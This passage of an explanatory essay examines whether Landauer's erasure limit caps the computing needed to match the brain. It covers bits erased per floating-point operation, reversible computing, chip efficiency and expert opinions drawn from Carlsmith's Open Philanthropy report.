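| Every neuron firing 2,000 times per second | 1.72 × 10^18 | 0.65 W | 22% |
| Conservative storage | 6.9 × 10^15 | 0.0026 W | 0.09% |
| Every neuron firing once per second | 8.6 × 10^14 | 0.0003 W | 0.01% |

The calculation is also inconsistent about how many numbers an operation involves. Ma and Guo count three when they work out the FLOP/s, but only two when they work out the erasures. If each operation erased all three, the minimum power would be 3.56 watts, more than the 3 watts available, and Landauer's principle would rule out their model's maximum.

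They call their minimum "merely a rough reference" and say that their model isn't well suited to floating-point operations. Yet they also treat the 79% as support for the model's storage and computing figures. That support is weak because any lower FLOP/s figure would also have fit within the 3 watts.

### Why the cost of a simulation doesn't show what the brain erases

Ma and Guo's calculation assumes that the brain performs the operations a computer would need and erases the same bits, but the brain need not do either. A computer simulating a frictionless pendulum needs many FLOPs and erases bits as it overwrites old numbers, while the pendulum itself erases nothing.

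Sandberg took the same step when he estimated that synapses are within a factor of 17 of the limit, or 7 with the correct logarithm. He based his estimate on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take about 1,200 FLOPs for each simulated millisecond. Sandberg notes that a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes only 13. Using that model would raise the corrected factor from 7 to about 650 for the same synapse.

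The comparison can give impossible results. If each FLOP in the Hodgkin–Huxley simulation erased 32 bits, simulating a synapse would take 38 million erasures per second, but a synapse's share of the brain's power allows only 8.4 million. Sandberg noted that erasing several digits per operation would reach the limit, and took this as a sign that synapses are efficient. A simpler explanation is that synapses don't erase the bits that a simulation erases.

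Other estimates of the brain's computing power give very different efficiencies by the same method. In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) cite an estimate that synapses perform the rough equivalent of at least 10^17 FLOP/s while the brain uses 15 watts. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would use 50,000 times the minimum energy if each FLOP required one erasure, or about 400 times the minimum if each required 128. They warn against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

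*Brain Efficiency* has a similar weakness where it compares the brain with graphics processors, because it estimates the brain's computing from what an equivalent machine would need. Cannell estimated that these chips are a factor of 10 to 100 from their practical limit and that the brain does a similar amount of computing with about a thirtieth of the power. He concluded that the brain must be close to the limit too. To find out how close the brain is to Landauer's limit, researchers would have to count the bits its own physical processes erase.

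## How many bits one floating-point operation erases

Ma and Guo assumed that each FLOP erases 128 bits, while Carlsmith's figure of 10^21 FLOP/s assumes eight. The definition of a FLOP specifies only the answer the machine must produce, so the number of bits erased depends on what the machine keeps, how engineers wire its gates, and whether one counts a single operation or a whole program. The counts range from less than a hundredth of a bit to several thousand bits.

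The maximum computing speed that Landauer's limit allows depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. A computer that runs on 20 watts at 310 kelvin and erases b bits per FLOP can do at most 6.7 × 10^21 / b FLOP/s.

### Two numbers in, one number out

Carlsmith uses the simplest count of erased bits. If a processor computes one n-bit result from two n-bit numbers and then overwrites both inputs, it starts with 2n bits and keeps at most n. It therefore erases at least n bits, which is 8 for an 8-bit FLOP and 32 for a 32-bit one. This count assumes that the inputs are uniformly random and that the processor saves neither of them.

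Keeping one of the inputs can reduce the number of bits erased to zero. If a processor replaces b with a + b and keeps a, subtracting a from the sum recovers b, so adding two whole numbers this way is logically reversible.

For multiplication, the exact loss is easy to work out with 2-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 3. There are 16 possible pairs, and if all are equally likely they carry 4 bits of entropy. Seven pairs give a product of 0. The products 2, 3 and 6 come from two pairs each, and 1, 4 and 9 from one pair each. The entropy of the product is therefore

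(7/16) log₂(16/7) + 3 × (2/16) log₂ 8 + 3 × (1/16) log₂ 16 = 2.40 bits,

and the multiplication loses 4 − 2.40 = 1.60 bits. Most of the loss comes from the zeros. Someone who sees a product of 9 knows that both factors were 3, but someone who sees a 0 has seven pairs to choose from.

The loss is less than n, which is 2 here, because the machine stores the exact product of the two 2-bit numbers, which can need four bits. Floating-point hardware usually rounds its results to the length of the inputs. Keeping only the top two of the four bits would raise the loss to 2.99 bits. Keeping the exact product and one of the factors would lower the loss to 0.5 bits, because the other factor can then be recovered unless the saved one is 0.

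Hänninen, Takala and Lent worked out the worst case for longer numbers in *Irreversible Bit Erasures in Binary Multipliers*. With n-bit factors, 2^(n+1) − 1 pairs give a product of zero, so it takes n + 1 extra bits to record which pair it was. For 8-bit factors, that is 511 pairs and 9 bits. A circuit could detect zeros and handle them separately. Any other product of 8-bit factors loses at most about 5 bits, according to a formula they fitted to small cases. Swapping the factors leaves the product unchanged, so their order is lost, which alone accounts for about one bit. The average loss for an exact 8-bit multiplication is therefore between about 1 and 5 bits, less than the eight the simple count gives.

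### Counting gate by gate

An ordinary multiplier computes a product in several steps using many small gates, and each gate can lose information that the machine as a whole still has.

Hänninen and colleagues counted these losses in multipliers designed for quantum-dot cellular automata, a proposed technology that stores a bit in the position of electrons in a tiny cell and reuses the signal energy as the bit moves on. Their most economical design does long multiplication as people do it on paper. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, which gives n² partial products, and then adds them up. The circuit consists of majority gates, which output whichever value at least two of their three inputs have. Turning three bits into one loses two bits if the inputs are evenly random. Each partial product takes one gate to compute and three more to add to the total, so the multiplier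 erases

4 × 2 × n² = 8n² bits.

For 8-bit numbers, this is 512 bits erased, compared with at most 9 if the multiplication is done in one indivisible step. The gap widens for longer numbers because the gate count grows with the square of n. For 32-bit numbers, it is 8,192 compared with 33.

The figure of 512 bits is a worst case for this design because it assumes that each AND gate erases two bits. With evenly random inputs, the average is only 1.19. Other designs can erase more. A design that feeds in a number bit by bit takes up less space, but it has to pad the input with zeros to keep the data in order, and its gates keep erasing bits while the padding passes through. It erases 16n² bits for n-bit numbers, or 1,024 when n is 8. A more complex design that handles two bits at a time erases 2,350.

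Heat from erasure would be a practical problem in the circuits that Hänninen and colleagues had in mind. The cells could switch at close to a terahertz, but earlier studies had found that this heat would limit molecular adders to tens of gigahertz at most and multipliers to about 200 gigahertz.

### Counting transistor switches

Almost all of today's chips use CMOS transistors, which in effect erase a bit every time they switch. Even a NOT gate, whose operation is logically reversible, erases a bit because each new result overwrites the previous one on its output wire. Condon and colleagues call this the overwriting model. In it, a gate that receives fresh, independent inputs on each run must release heat unless its output never changes.

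Carlsmith cites two counts of the transistors involved in a digital multiplication. Rahul Sarpeshkar gave 3,000 for an 8-bit multiplication in 1998, and Asadi and Navi gave more than 20,000 for a 32-bit one in 2007. If every transistor switched once, the number of bits erased would equal the number of transistors. Sarpeshkar also counted only 4 to 8 transistors in an analogue multiplier, which represents numbers as continuous currents or voltages, so the count depends on the kind of machine as much as on the arithmetic.

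Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that only around 10% of transistors switch on any given step. For a bare 4-bit multiplier, they estimate 300 transistors and 30 switches. At that rate, about 300 of Sarpeshkar's 3,000 transistors would switch, fewer than the 512 erasures in the worst-case gate count.

A working chip contains much more than multipliers. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz. Ho and colleagues divided its transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it completes per clock cycle and got 148,000 transistors per operation. They thought at least a third of the circuitry serves 16-bit arithmetic. If 10% of that third switches, about 5,000 transistors switch per operation. So "thousands of bits per FLOP" is a fair estimate for a whole chip, though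 probably too high for the multiplier alone.

### Counting a whole program

All these counts charge each operation for information that the program may not need to lose. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, shows how large the difference can be. Each of the million entries in the answer takes 1,000 multiplications and about 1,000 additions, so the whole calculation takes 2 × 10^9 FLOPs. If the entries are 8-bit numbers, the two matrices together hold

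2 × 1,000² × 8 = 1.6 × 10^7 bits.

A deterministic program can't lose more information than its inputs contained. Averaged over all the operations, the unavoidable loss is therefore at most 0.008 bits per FLOP, a thousandth of the eight bits in the simple count. If the matrices are needed afterwards, the program can keep them in memory, and the unavoidable loss is zero.

For N × N matrices of n-bit numbers, the same calculation gives n/N bits per FLOP. The program erases fewer bits per operation when the matrices are larger, because it uses each number N times but has to erase it only once.

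To reach this figure, the program has to clear its intermediate results without erasing them. Charles Bennett showed how in 1973. The machine computes the answer in reversible steps, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns every intermediate result to zero.

Matrix multiplication suits this method unusually well. The machine can multiply two entries into a blank cell, add the product to a running total, and then undo the multiplication to clear the cell. Both entries are still in memory, so every step is reversible. The program does three operations instead of two and needs hardly any extra memory. But the method depends on exact arithmetic. Floating-point addition rounds the total, and the machine can't reverse that step unless it has saved the digits it rounded off.

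Other programs need more memory to run reversibly. Bennett's original method records the whole history of a computation, so its memory use can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Later methods use less memory but take longer. According to Condon and colleagues, it is an open question whether every program can run reversibly with at most a constant-factor increase in time and memory.

A program that uses each number only a few times saves much less. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, calculated the Landauer cost of fitting a straight line through zero to n data points. Each point is a pair of numbers x and y, and the best slope is

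w = Σxy / Σx².

The machine takes in n pairs, saves the slope and clears everything else. Its Landauer cost is therefore

kT ln 2 × [n H(x, y) − H(w)],

where H(x, y) is the entropy of one stored pair and H(w) is the entropy of the stored slope. The slope is a single number, so with many data points nearly all the information in the data is lost, and the heat grows in proportion to n.

This formula also gives the loss per FLOP. Each data point is a pair of numbers and takes two multiplications and two additions to process. With 32-bit numbers, a pair holds at most 64 bits, so the loss is at most 16 bits per FLOP. That figure doesn't fall as the dataset grows, because each new point adds more bits to erase as well as four more operations.

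The real loss is somewhat lower because a 32-bit number rarely carries 32 bits of information. Single-precision numbers use one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significant digits. If the numbers follow a standard bell curve, most of them have one of a few exponents, so the eight exponent bits carry only about 2.5 bits of entropy. The significant digits are close to evenly random. Each number therefore carries about 26 bits, and the loss is about 13 bits per FLOP when x and y are unrelated. If x and y are closely related, the loss is lower still because y is partly predictable from x. If the line accounts for 100 times as much of the variance in y as the noise does, each pair carries about 3.3 fewer bits.

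D'Ambrosia and colleagues also analysed stochastic gradient descent, which starts with a guess for the slope and improves it a little with each batch of new data. Using this method hardly changes the minimum. Each step replaces the old slope with a new one, and their entropies cancel from one step to the next, leaving the entropy of all the data minus the entropy of the final slope. The formulas leave out the heat from clearing intermediate results, so a real machine would release more.

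### How the layout of a circuit changes the heat

Two circuits can compute the same function with the same number of gates and still release different amounts of heat. Condon and colleagues show this for circuits that take n uniformly random bits and check whether all of them are 1. The circuits combine the bits with AND gates, keep the final answer, and erase everything else.

One layout, a tree, combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. The other, a chain, combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, then the fourth, and so on. For 1,024 inputs, both need 1,023 AND gates. The gates write into blank cells and keep their inputs, so all the heat comes from the erasures that follow.

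Both circuits erase the 1,024 input bits, which releases at least 1,024 kT ln 2 of heat. They differ in how predictable their partial results are. The chain's partial results are 1 with probability 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16, so after a few steps they are almost always 0 and take hardly any energy to clear. Together they add only about 2.2 bits. In the tree, half of the partial results, 512 of them, combine just two inputs, and each has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Including the higher layers, the tree's partial results add about 506 bits.

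| Layout for 1,024 inputs | AND gates one after another | Bits of heat from inputs | Extra bits from partial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| Chain | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2.2 |

The tree is about 100 times faster and releases about 50% more heat. The additional heat is entropy production, because the partial results contain no information beyond what is in the inputs. As with Alice and Bob, the erasing devices can't use this overlap because each can access only its own cell.

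Sorting gives a similar result on a larger scale. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which takes two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Each comparator loses up to one bit, the information about whether it made a swap. If 1,024 different numbers arrive in random order, sorting them loses log₂(1,024!), or about 8,770 bits. A network Kenneth Batcher published in 1968 uses 24,063 comparators for this many numbers.

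Condon and colleagues proved that the heat from Batcher's network grows in proportion to n(log n)², as does its number of comparators, while the information lost grows only as n log n. For long enough lists, nearly all the heat is therefore entropy production. Many comparators receive pairs that could plausibly be in either order, and each must release the heat of erasing a substantial part of a bit, even when the network has already lost the corresponding information elsewhere.

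Putting a network that almost sorts the list in front of Batcher's reduces the total heat to the order of n log n. The combined circuit has more comparators, but most pairs now reach Batcher's comparators in the right order, and engineers could in principle build comparators that release very little heat on such pairs. Adding gates can therefore reduce the heat, so the number of operations is a poor guide to the minimum heat.

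Condon and colleagues also designed a sorting circuit with no entropy production. It keeps the original list while it computes the sorted one, then erases the original one item at a time. Each erasure uses the sorted list and the remaining items, which together narrow down what the next item can be. The heat then equals the information that sorting loses. This result assumes that engineers can build any gate the second law allows and run it arbitrarily slowly, and current chips are far from that.

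### Converting the erasure bound into FLOP/s

The table divides 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second by several of these counts. Each result is the most floating-point operations per second that a computer could perform with 20 watts at 310 kelvin if each operation erased exactly the counted number of bits and each erasure released only the Landauer limit in heat.

| What is counted | Bits per FLOP | Maximum FLOP/s | Question it suits |
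|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 0.008 | 8.4 × 10^23 | What erasure alone forbids for this program if it undoes its intermediate results |
| One bit per operation | 1 | 6.7 × 10^21 | What follows if every operation erases a single bit |
| Overwriting the inputs, 8-bit | 8 | 8.4 × 10^20 | How fast an ideal machine could be if it saved no inputs |
| Overwriting the inputs, 32-bit | 32 | 2.1 × 10^20 | The same question at higher precision |
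| Gates of an 8-bit multiplier, worst case | 512 | 1.3 × 10^19 | How fast a standard digital design could be with ideal gates |
| Every transistor of an 8-bit multiplier | 3,000 | 2.2 × 10^18 | The same question if each transistor erased a bit |

The maximum falls by a factor of nearly 400,000 from the top row to the bottom, though every row assumes the same physics and power. The 8-bit overwriting row is usually used for rough conversions. It assumes a machine that does each operation separately and perfectly, so its maximum is too high for any known digital design and too low for a machine that can undo its work. The 512-bit row is better for estimating what conventional arithmetic could achieve with gates working at Landauer's limit, and Carlsmith's figure of about 10^19 for 8-bit multiplication is based on it.

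Only the top row gives a limit for machines that compute reversibly, and it applies to one program. The minimum depends on how many times a program uses each of its inputs, so no single row could cover all programs. All the rows describe computers, and whether the brain does anything like a FLOP is a separate question.

### How far real chips are from the limit

Real chips use so much energy per operation that the choice of row makes no practical difference to them. In 2020, Carlsmith compared the limit with the V100, which could do about 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision on 300 watts, or 3 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP. The Landauer limit at room temperature (300 kelvin) is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so each FLOP used about 10^9 times the limit.

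According to Ho and colleagues, the H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision on 700 watts. It therefore uses 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, or 2.5 × 10^8 times Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues also cite a doubling in the energy efficiency of graphics processors about every 2.7 years. If that trend has continued since 2023, the best chips at the end of 2026 would use roughly 10^8 times the limit for a 16-bit FLOP.

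These ratios are per FLOP, and each FLOP in a real chip erases many bits. Carlsmith estimates that digital computers use only 10^5 to 10^6 times the limit in energy for each bit they erase. For the V100, that estimate matches the per-FLOP ratio if each FLOP erases 1,000 to 10,000 bits, which is consistent with the estimate of about 5,000 transistor switches per FLOP.

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for a typical 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across a chip, and 5,000 for fetching one bit from external memory. Fetching a bit uses over 30 times as much energy as the 16-bit operation.

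The ratio for a whole program is even larger. At the H100's 16-bit rate, multiplying the two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices uses about 1.4 millijoules. Erasing the 1.6 × 10^7 input bits at Landauer's limit would use 4.6 × 10^-14 joules, about 30 billion times less.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much more energy-efficient CMOS chips could get. They considered 4-bit operations, because low precision takes less energy, and added up two losses. One is the energy a transistor loses when it switches, which they estimated at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, or about 10 to 350 times the limit. It is this high because a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, and ordinary CMOS dissipates that energy. They multiplied this loss by 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP, where the upper figure allows for control circuits and other overheads.

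The other loss comes from charging the wires between transistors. Transistors have shrunk, but the wires' capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Ho and colleagues allowed for capacitance to fall tenfold at most, with 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per transistor and voltages from 0.6 down to 0.1 volts. Switching is theoretically possible at 0.036 volts, but they judged that the error correction needed at that voltage would cancel the savings. They left out leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, because modern designs have made it very small.

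Drawing values at random from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOPs per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. If energy grows with the square of the precision, a 16-bit FLOP takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the H100 is about 207 times less efficient than the best possible CMOS chip.

| Hardware | Precision | Joules per FLOP | Multiple of the limit at 300 K | FLOP/s on 20 watts |
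|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 3 × 10^-12 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 6.7 × 10^12 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 7.1 × 10^-13 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 2.8 × 10^13 |
| Best CMOS chip, central estimate | 16-bit | 3.4 × 10^-15 | 1.2 × 10^6 | 5.9 × 10^15 |
| Best CMOS chip, central estimate | 4-bit | 2.1 × 10^-16 | 7.4 × 10^4 | 9.4 × 10^16 |

If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would improve by a factor of 207 in about 21 years and reach this ceiling in the mid-2040s. At that point, they would still use over a million times the Landauer limit for each 16-bit FLOP.

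The estimate covers only chips that lose their signal energy each time they switch. Engineers have studied CMOS circuits that recover most of that energy. *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations of one such multiplier, which charges its wires gradually and uses Bennett's method of undoing intermediate results. Ho and colleagues excluded these circuits because they would require a substantial redesign of the hardware, so the factor of 207 doesn't limit such circuits.

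## Whether the erasure bound limits the FLOP/s needed to match the brain

A computer that runs on 20 watts at body temperature and erases at least one bit per FLOP can do at most 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the brain, which also runs on about 20 watts, worked by doing FLOPs, then 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. But the brain may work quite differently, in which case a limit on how many bits it can erase does not by itself limit the FLOP/s needed to match it.

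### Bricks, mortar and steel

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith explains the gap with an analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river, and each brick needs a pound of mortar. The builders of the old bridge nearby used at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the old bridge is brick, it has at most 100,000 bricks, so 100,000 are enough to build another. But it might be made of steel beams that each need a pound of mortar and do the work of 50 bricks. It could then contain 100,000 beams, and a brick bridge to replace it might need 5 million bricks.

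The bricks stand for FLOPs, the mortar for bit erasures and the old bridge for the brain. Landauer's principle limits the mortar. To get a limit on bricks, one also has to show that this ratio is at most 1:

FLOP/s needed to match the brain ÷ bits the brain erases per second.

The ratio is at most f/e, where f is the number of FLOPs needed to replace a useful operation and e is the number of bits that operation erases.

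Landauer's principle cannot supply this ratio, because a calculation that loses very little information can still take many operations. The philosopher of physics David Wallace suggested factoring to Carlsmith as an example. The number 8,633 is the product of the primes 89 and 97, and of no other pair of primes, so going from the product to its factors loses no information, and the minimum energy Landauer's principle sets for it is zero. Yet for products hundreds of digits long, every published method for ordinary computers takes an enormous number of operations. If the brain did useful work of this kind without erasing bits, the erasure bound would not limit the FLOP/s needed to match it.

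Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted, though not all, were confident that the ratio is far below 1. Their reasons concern both the kind of calculation a brain has to do and the parts it is built from.

### Why useful operations might erase bits

Riedel told Open Philanthropy that he thought matching the brain was very unlikely to take more than one FLOP per erased bit. One of his reasons is that the brain discards nearly all the information it receives in perception. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons scatter off it towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce all this to a simple answer, such as whether to dodge left or right.

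By one estimate that Carlsmith cites in his report for Open Philanthropy, the retina takes in 36 billion bits per second and passes on 20 million, or one bit in 1,800. At that rate, two retinas discard about 7 × 10^10 bits per second, which is a large amount but still much too little to support the argument. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the retinas discard only one bit for every 14,000 FLOPs. Most of the erasures the argument requires would have to happen in the intermediate steps, as they do when a computer overwrites its partial results.

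Riedel expects the intermediate steps to erase bits too. He points out that practical programs use many irreversible steps, with exceptions such as Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. Like Wallace, he uses factoring as an example, but he argues the opposite. A program that factors a large number takes exponentially more steps than its input has bits, so if those steps are irreversible, it erases far more bits than it was given.

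Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that he expects roughly one erasure per operation in computing systems generally. His intuition comes from simple operations on small amounts of information, where a device doesn't usually do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. He accepted that a computer can transform an image in complicated ways without losing information, but he expected this to raise the required FLOPs only by a small factor.

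The way neurons fire gives some support to the premise that the brain erases at least one bit for every useful operation. A spike resets the voltage across a neuron's membrane, whatever combination of inputs raised it. If that voltage carries information the brain uses, each spike erases some of it. Many different theories of how the brain computes include this kind of erasure. Still, Carlsmith did not find these arguments decisive. They make it likely that the brain erases many bits, but they don't show that it erases at least one for every useful operation.

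The ratio also depends on how much of the brain's computation a single FLOP can replace. Riedel thought one FLOP per operation would be enough, assuming that the brain does digital or analogue computation that a digital computer can simulate with modest overhead. He gave a small probability to this being false and would be fairly shocked if it were. He also suggested counting simple logic operations, which correspond to erasures more directly than FLOPs do. By that measure, one FLOP per operation looks like more than enough. The 8-bit multiplier that Hänninen and colleagues analysed has about 256 gates, so if a useful operation in the brain is no more complicated than one gate, a FLOP involves far more logic than is needed to replace that operation.

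### Why the brain's parts probably waste energy

The case is stronger if it rests on energy instead of erasures. If each useful operation in the brain dissipates at least kT ln 2, whether or not it erases anything, and one FLOP can replace it, then 20 watts again gives a ceiling of 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain's known signalling events meet the energy condition, since even one release of neurotransmitter uses millions of times kT ln 2.

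Kaplan thought the brain is badly suited to doing its important computing elsewhere, in some hidden and very efficient process, because the brain is warm and noisy. To make a signal stand out from noise, a cell has to make it bigger, and the additional energy ends up as heat. He thought nearly every process in the brain works like this. Diffusion also wastes energy. Neurotransmitter molecules spread out as they drift across a synapse, which raises total entropy.

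Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers at Sandia National Laboratories, makes a similar comparison in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). Engineers in his field can use inertia to carry a signal at the speed of light, losing very little of its energy as heat. The brain relies on diffusion, which has no inertia to use. Frank saw no sign of anything like reversible computing in biology, and said most of life seems to run on strongly driven, irreversible processes.

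Reversible hardware is also hard to control, as Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020). Unlike an ordinary computer, a reversible one cannot spend energy to force its parts into whatever state the next step needs. Its designer therefore has to account for every stray variable that could affect the result and make the calculation work whatever values those variables have. Physicists can build single devices that come close to Landauer's limit, as the laboratory tests show, but no useful large computer is anywhere near it. Riedel thought it reasonable to guess that brains have not solved this problem either.

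Carlsmith considers the argument about wasteful parts the better one, but he concedes that it no longer relies on Landauer's principle. The original argument went from energy to erasures and then from erasures to FLOPs. This one goes straight from energy to FLOPs, so kT ln 2 has no special status as the threshold.

Assuming a higher minimum energy per operation gives much lower limits. If a useful operation takes at least one ATP molecule, the brain can do about 1.5 × 10^20 per second. Christiano was very willing to bet that the equivalent of a FLOP takes at least ten, which would lower the limit to 1.5 × 10^19. If the smallest useful operation is one release of neurotransmitter, which uses about 160,000 ATP molecules, the limit is 9 × 10^14. These figures may well be closer to the truth than the erasure bound, but choosing among them requires a view about how the brain computes, and the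 argument from physics was attractive because it didn't require one.

### Whether reversible computing breaks the link

In principle, a machine can do any calculation in logically reversible steps by using Bennett's method of undoing intermediate results. Riedel says a version Bennett published in 1989 makes a large calculation at most two or three times slower. If the brain worked like this, it could do many useful operations for each bit it erased.

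Reversible steps still need some energy to make progress. Condon and colleagues describe the states of a reversible calculation as points along a line. Without a push forward, the machine moves back and forth along the line at random and needs about t² moves to advance t steps. Bennett proposed driving it forward with much less than kT ln 2 of energy per step.

If a reversible machine is driven forward by only 0.01 kT per step, it moves forward only slightly more often than back, so a calculation of a million steps takes about 200 million moves. It dissipates about 10,000 kT, plus roughly 10 kT at the end to hold the machine in its final state. Erasing a random bit at every step would be faster but would dissipate at least 690,000 kT, about 70 times as much.

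Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that this saving disappears if anyone wants to use the machine again. The machine has to store enough information to undo its work, and its user must erase that record and the old input before starting the next calculation. He said that statistical physicists now see logically reversible computing as a non-starter. Riedel was sceptical of this kind of objection. He agreed that taking in new inputs and writing new outputs requires erasures, but said that most interesting calculations use far more memory while running than their inputs and outputs take up.

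Riedel is right about the intermediate results, because running the calculation backwards clears them without erasing information. The old inputs remain, and the number of erasures they require per FLOP depends on the program. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers requires at most 0.008 erasures per FLOP, while fitting a line to 32-bit data can require about 13. Erasing everything that two retinas take in would require only about 2 × 10^-10 watts at Landauer's limit. Having to erase old inputs therefore doesn't imply a rule of one erasure per operation. Thermal noise could add many more bits to erase, but how many depends on the brain's hardware.

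A calculation that loses almost no information may still need extra memory or erasure to run efficiently. Multiplying two primes loses at most one bit, the order of the factors. But cryptographers have long assumed that ordinary computers cannot factor large products efficiently. If they are right, no efficient reversible circuit can turn two large primes into their product and leave nothing else behind, because running it backwards would factor the product efficiently. An efficient machine has to keep the primes, which takes up memory, or erase them, which releases up to 2n kT ln 2 of heat for two n-bit primes.

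Condon and colleagues make this point about one-way functions in general, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It narrows the objection from reversible computing, because a low minimum energy under Landauer's principle does not guarantee that an efficient machine can reach that minimum. But the objection remains, because a machine with enough memory can keep its inputs until it finishes a long calculation and erase them only once.

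### Whether brains could have evolved reversible steps

Riedel argued that converting a program into reversible steps is not worthwhile on hardware that dissipates thousands of kT per operation, because other losses are much larger than the heat from erasing bits. This is a good reason not to convert today's software, but Christiano pointed out that it may not apply to brains. He did not regard irreversible operations as more natural than reversible ones. If cells could carry out useful reversible steps, brains might have evolved to rely on them from the start, with nothing to convert.

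Christiano imagined proteins that could multiply a list of numbers by a large adjustable matrix. Landauer's principle would not forbid this, provided that the multiplication could be undone. A rotation, for example, can be undone by rotating back. Rotating a list of 1,000 numbers takes a computer about 2 million FLOPs, yet it loses no information. Christiano noted that matrices of this kind are just as useful for deep learning as any others. Matching a brain with such proteins could take far more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Kaplan did not think this was a helpful example of what a brain could be doing.

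Kaplan's argument from evolution makes it less likely that human neurons do a great deal of hidden internal computing. Neurons do not differ much between species, so if human neurons did this, the neurons of very simple animals probably would too, which he found implausible in animals with only a few neurons. Anyone who believes in such computing needs to explain when it evolved and what it was for. The argument is a judgement of plausibility, so it does not rule out hidden computing.

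People sometimes cite the synthesis of RNA, the working copy that cells make of their genes, as an example of nearly reversible computing in biology. Kaplan was surprised by this example and distinguished processes that create almost no entropy from those that can merely run in both directions. A person can zip and unzip a zipper, for example, but both movements give off waste heat.

Frank was the most open to the possibility. He suggested that chemical reactions close to equilibrium, such as those that keep conditions inside a cell stable, might do something useful for thinking while dissipating less than kT per operation. The slow changes involved in learning might also dissipate less per update than spikes do. Nobody has ruled out that such processes matter to thinking, though there is no evidence that they do. As a first approximation, he thought it reasonable to assume they would add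 little to the work of simulating a brain. He leaned weakly towards the view that a digital model of thinking could leave them out.

Christiano denied that the energy needed to erase bits is enough to prove a limit on FLOP/s, but he thought experts in physics, chemistry and computer engineering would find it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than one bit per useful FLOP. He thought a brain that did so would be far more impressive than any other biological machinery he knew of. Carlsmith suggests looking for a direct counterexample, a biological system that dissipates less than kT ln 2 while doing useful work that takes more than one FLOP to reproduce.

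### Chemistry that is hard to simulate

Even if every useful operation erases a bit, the erasure bound doesn't limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain if a computer needs many FLOPs to replace each operation. Wolpert warned that the brain can carry out some operations directly through its chemistry, and that these could be difficult to simulate in silicon. A cell might combine the effects of many interacting molecules in one reaction, while a computer would have to calculate each interaction separately at every small time step.

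A neuron could in principle do a lot of computation even if few bits go in and out. Christiano gives the example of a neuron whose inputs encode a logical formula and whose output indicates whether any setting of its variables makes the formula true. With 50 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10^15 settings to check, although the answer is a single bit. He offered this only as a theoretical possibility, and was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could even classify handwritten digits.

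However, matching the brain's performance does not require simulating its chemistry. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. It does not need to reproduce the brain's random noise exactly either.

Computers show how much difference this makes. A V100 graphics processor performs 10^14 FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so someone who did not understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Programmers have also simulated the transistors of a 6502, a simple processor that originally ran at about a million cycles per second. On a computer a thousand times faster than the original, the simulated chip ran at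 a thousand cycles per second.

Likewise, simulating every molecule in a brain might take vastly more FLOPs than the brain's tasks require. But neuroscientists do not yet know which details of the brain matter for those tasks, whereas engineers know which details of a V100 matter to its users. The premise that one FLOP replaces one operation is therefore plausible, but nobody has derived it from physics.

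### Testing the bound on high estimates

The erasure bound matters most for theories that attribute an unusually large amount of computing to the brain. The table gives the minimum power each estimate would need at 310 kelvin if every operation erased one bit.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses, high end | 10^17 | 0.0003 W |
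| Deep networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up, high end | 10^20 | 0.3 W |
| Proteins as processors | 10^21 | 3 W |
| Deep network that imitates a neuron, scaled up | 10^21 | 3 W |
| Microtubules | 10^27 | 3 million W |
| Simulation of single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^22 W |

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff has proposed that the brain computes with microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. He estimates that they perform roughly 10^27 operations per second, or about 10^16 per neuron. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would need 3 megawatts, about 150,000 times the 20 watts it actually uses. To stay within 20 watts, each operation could dissipate only about five millionths of kT on average, enough to erase at most about seven millionths of a bit.

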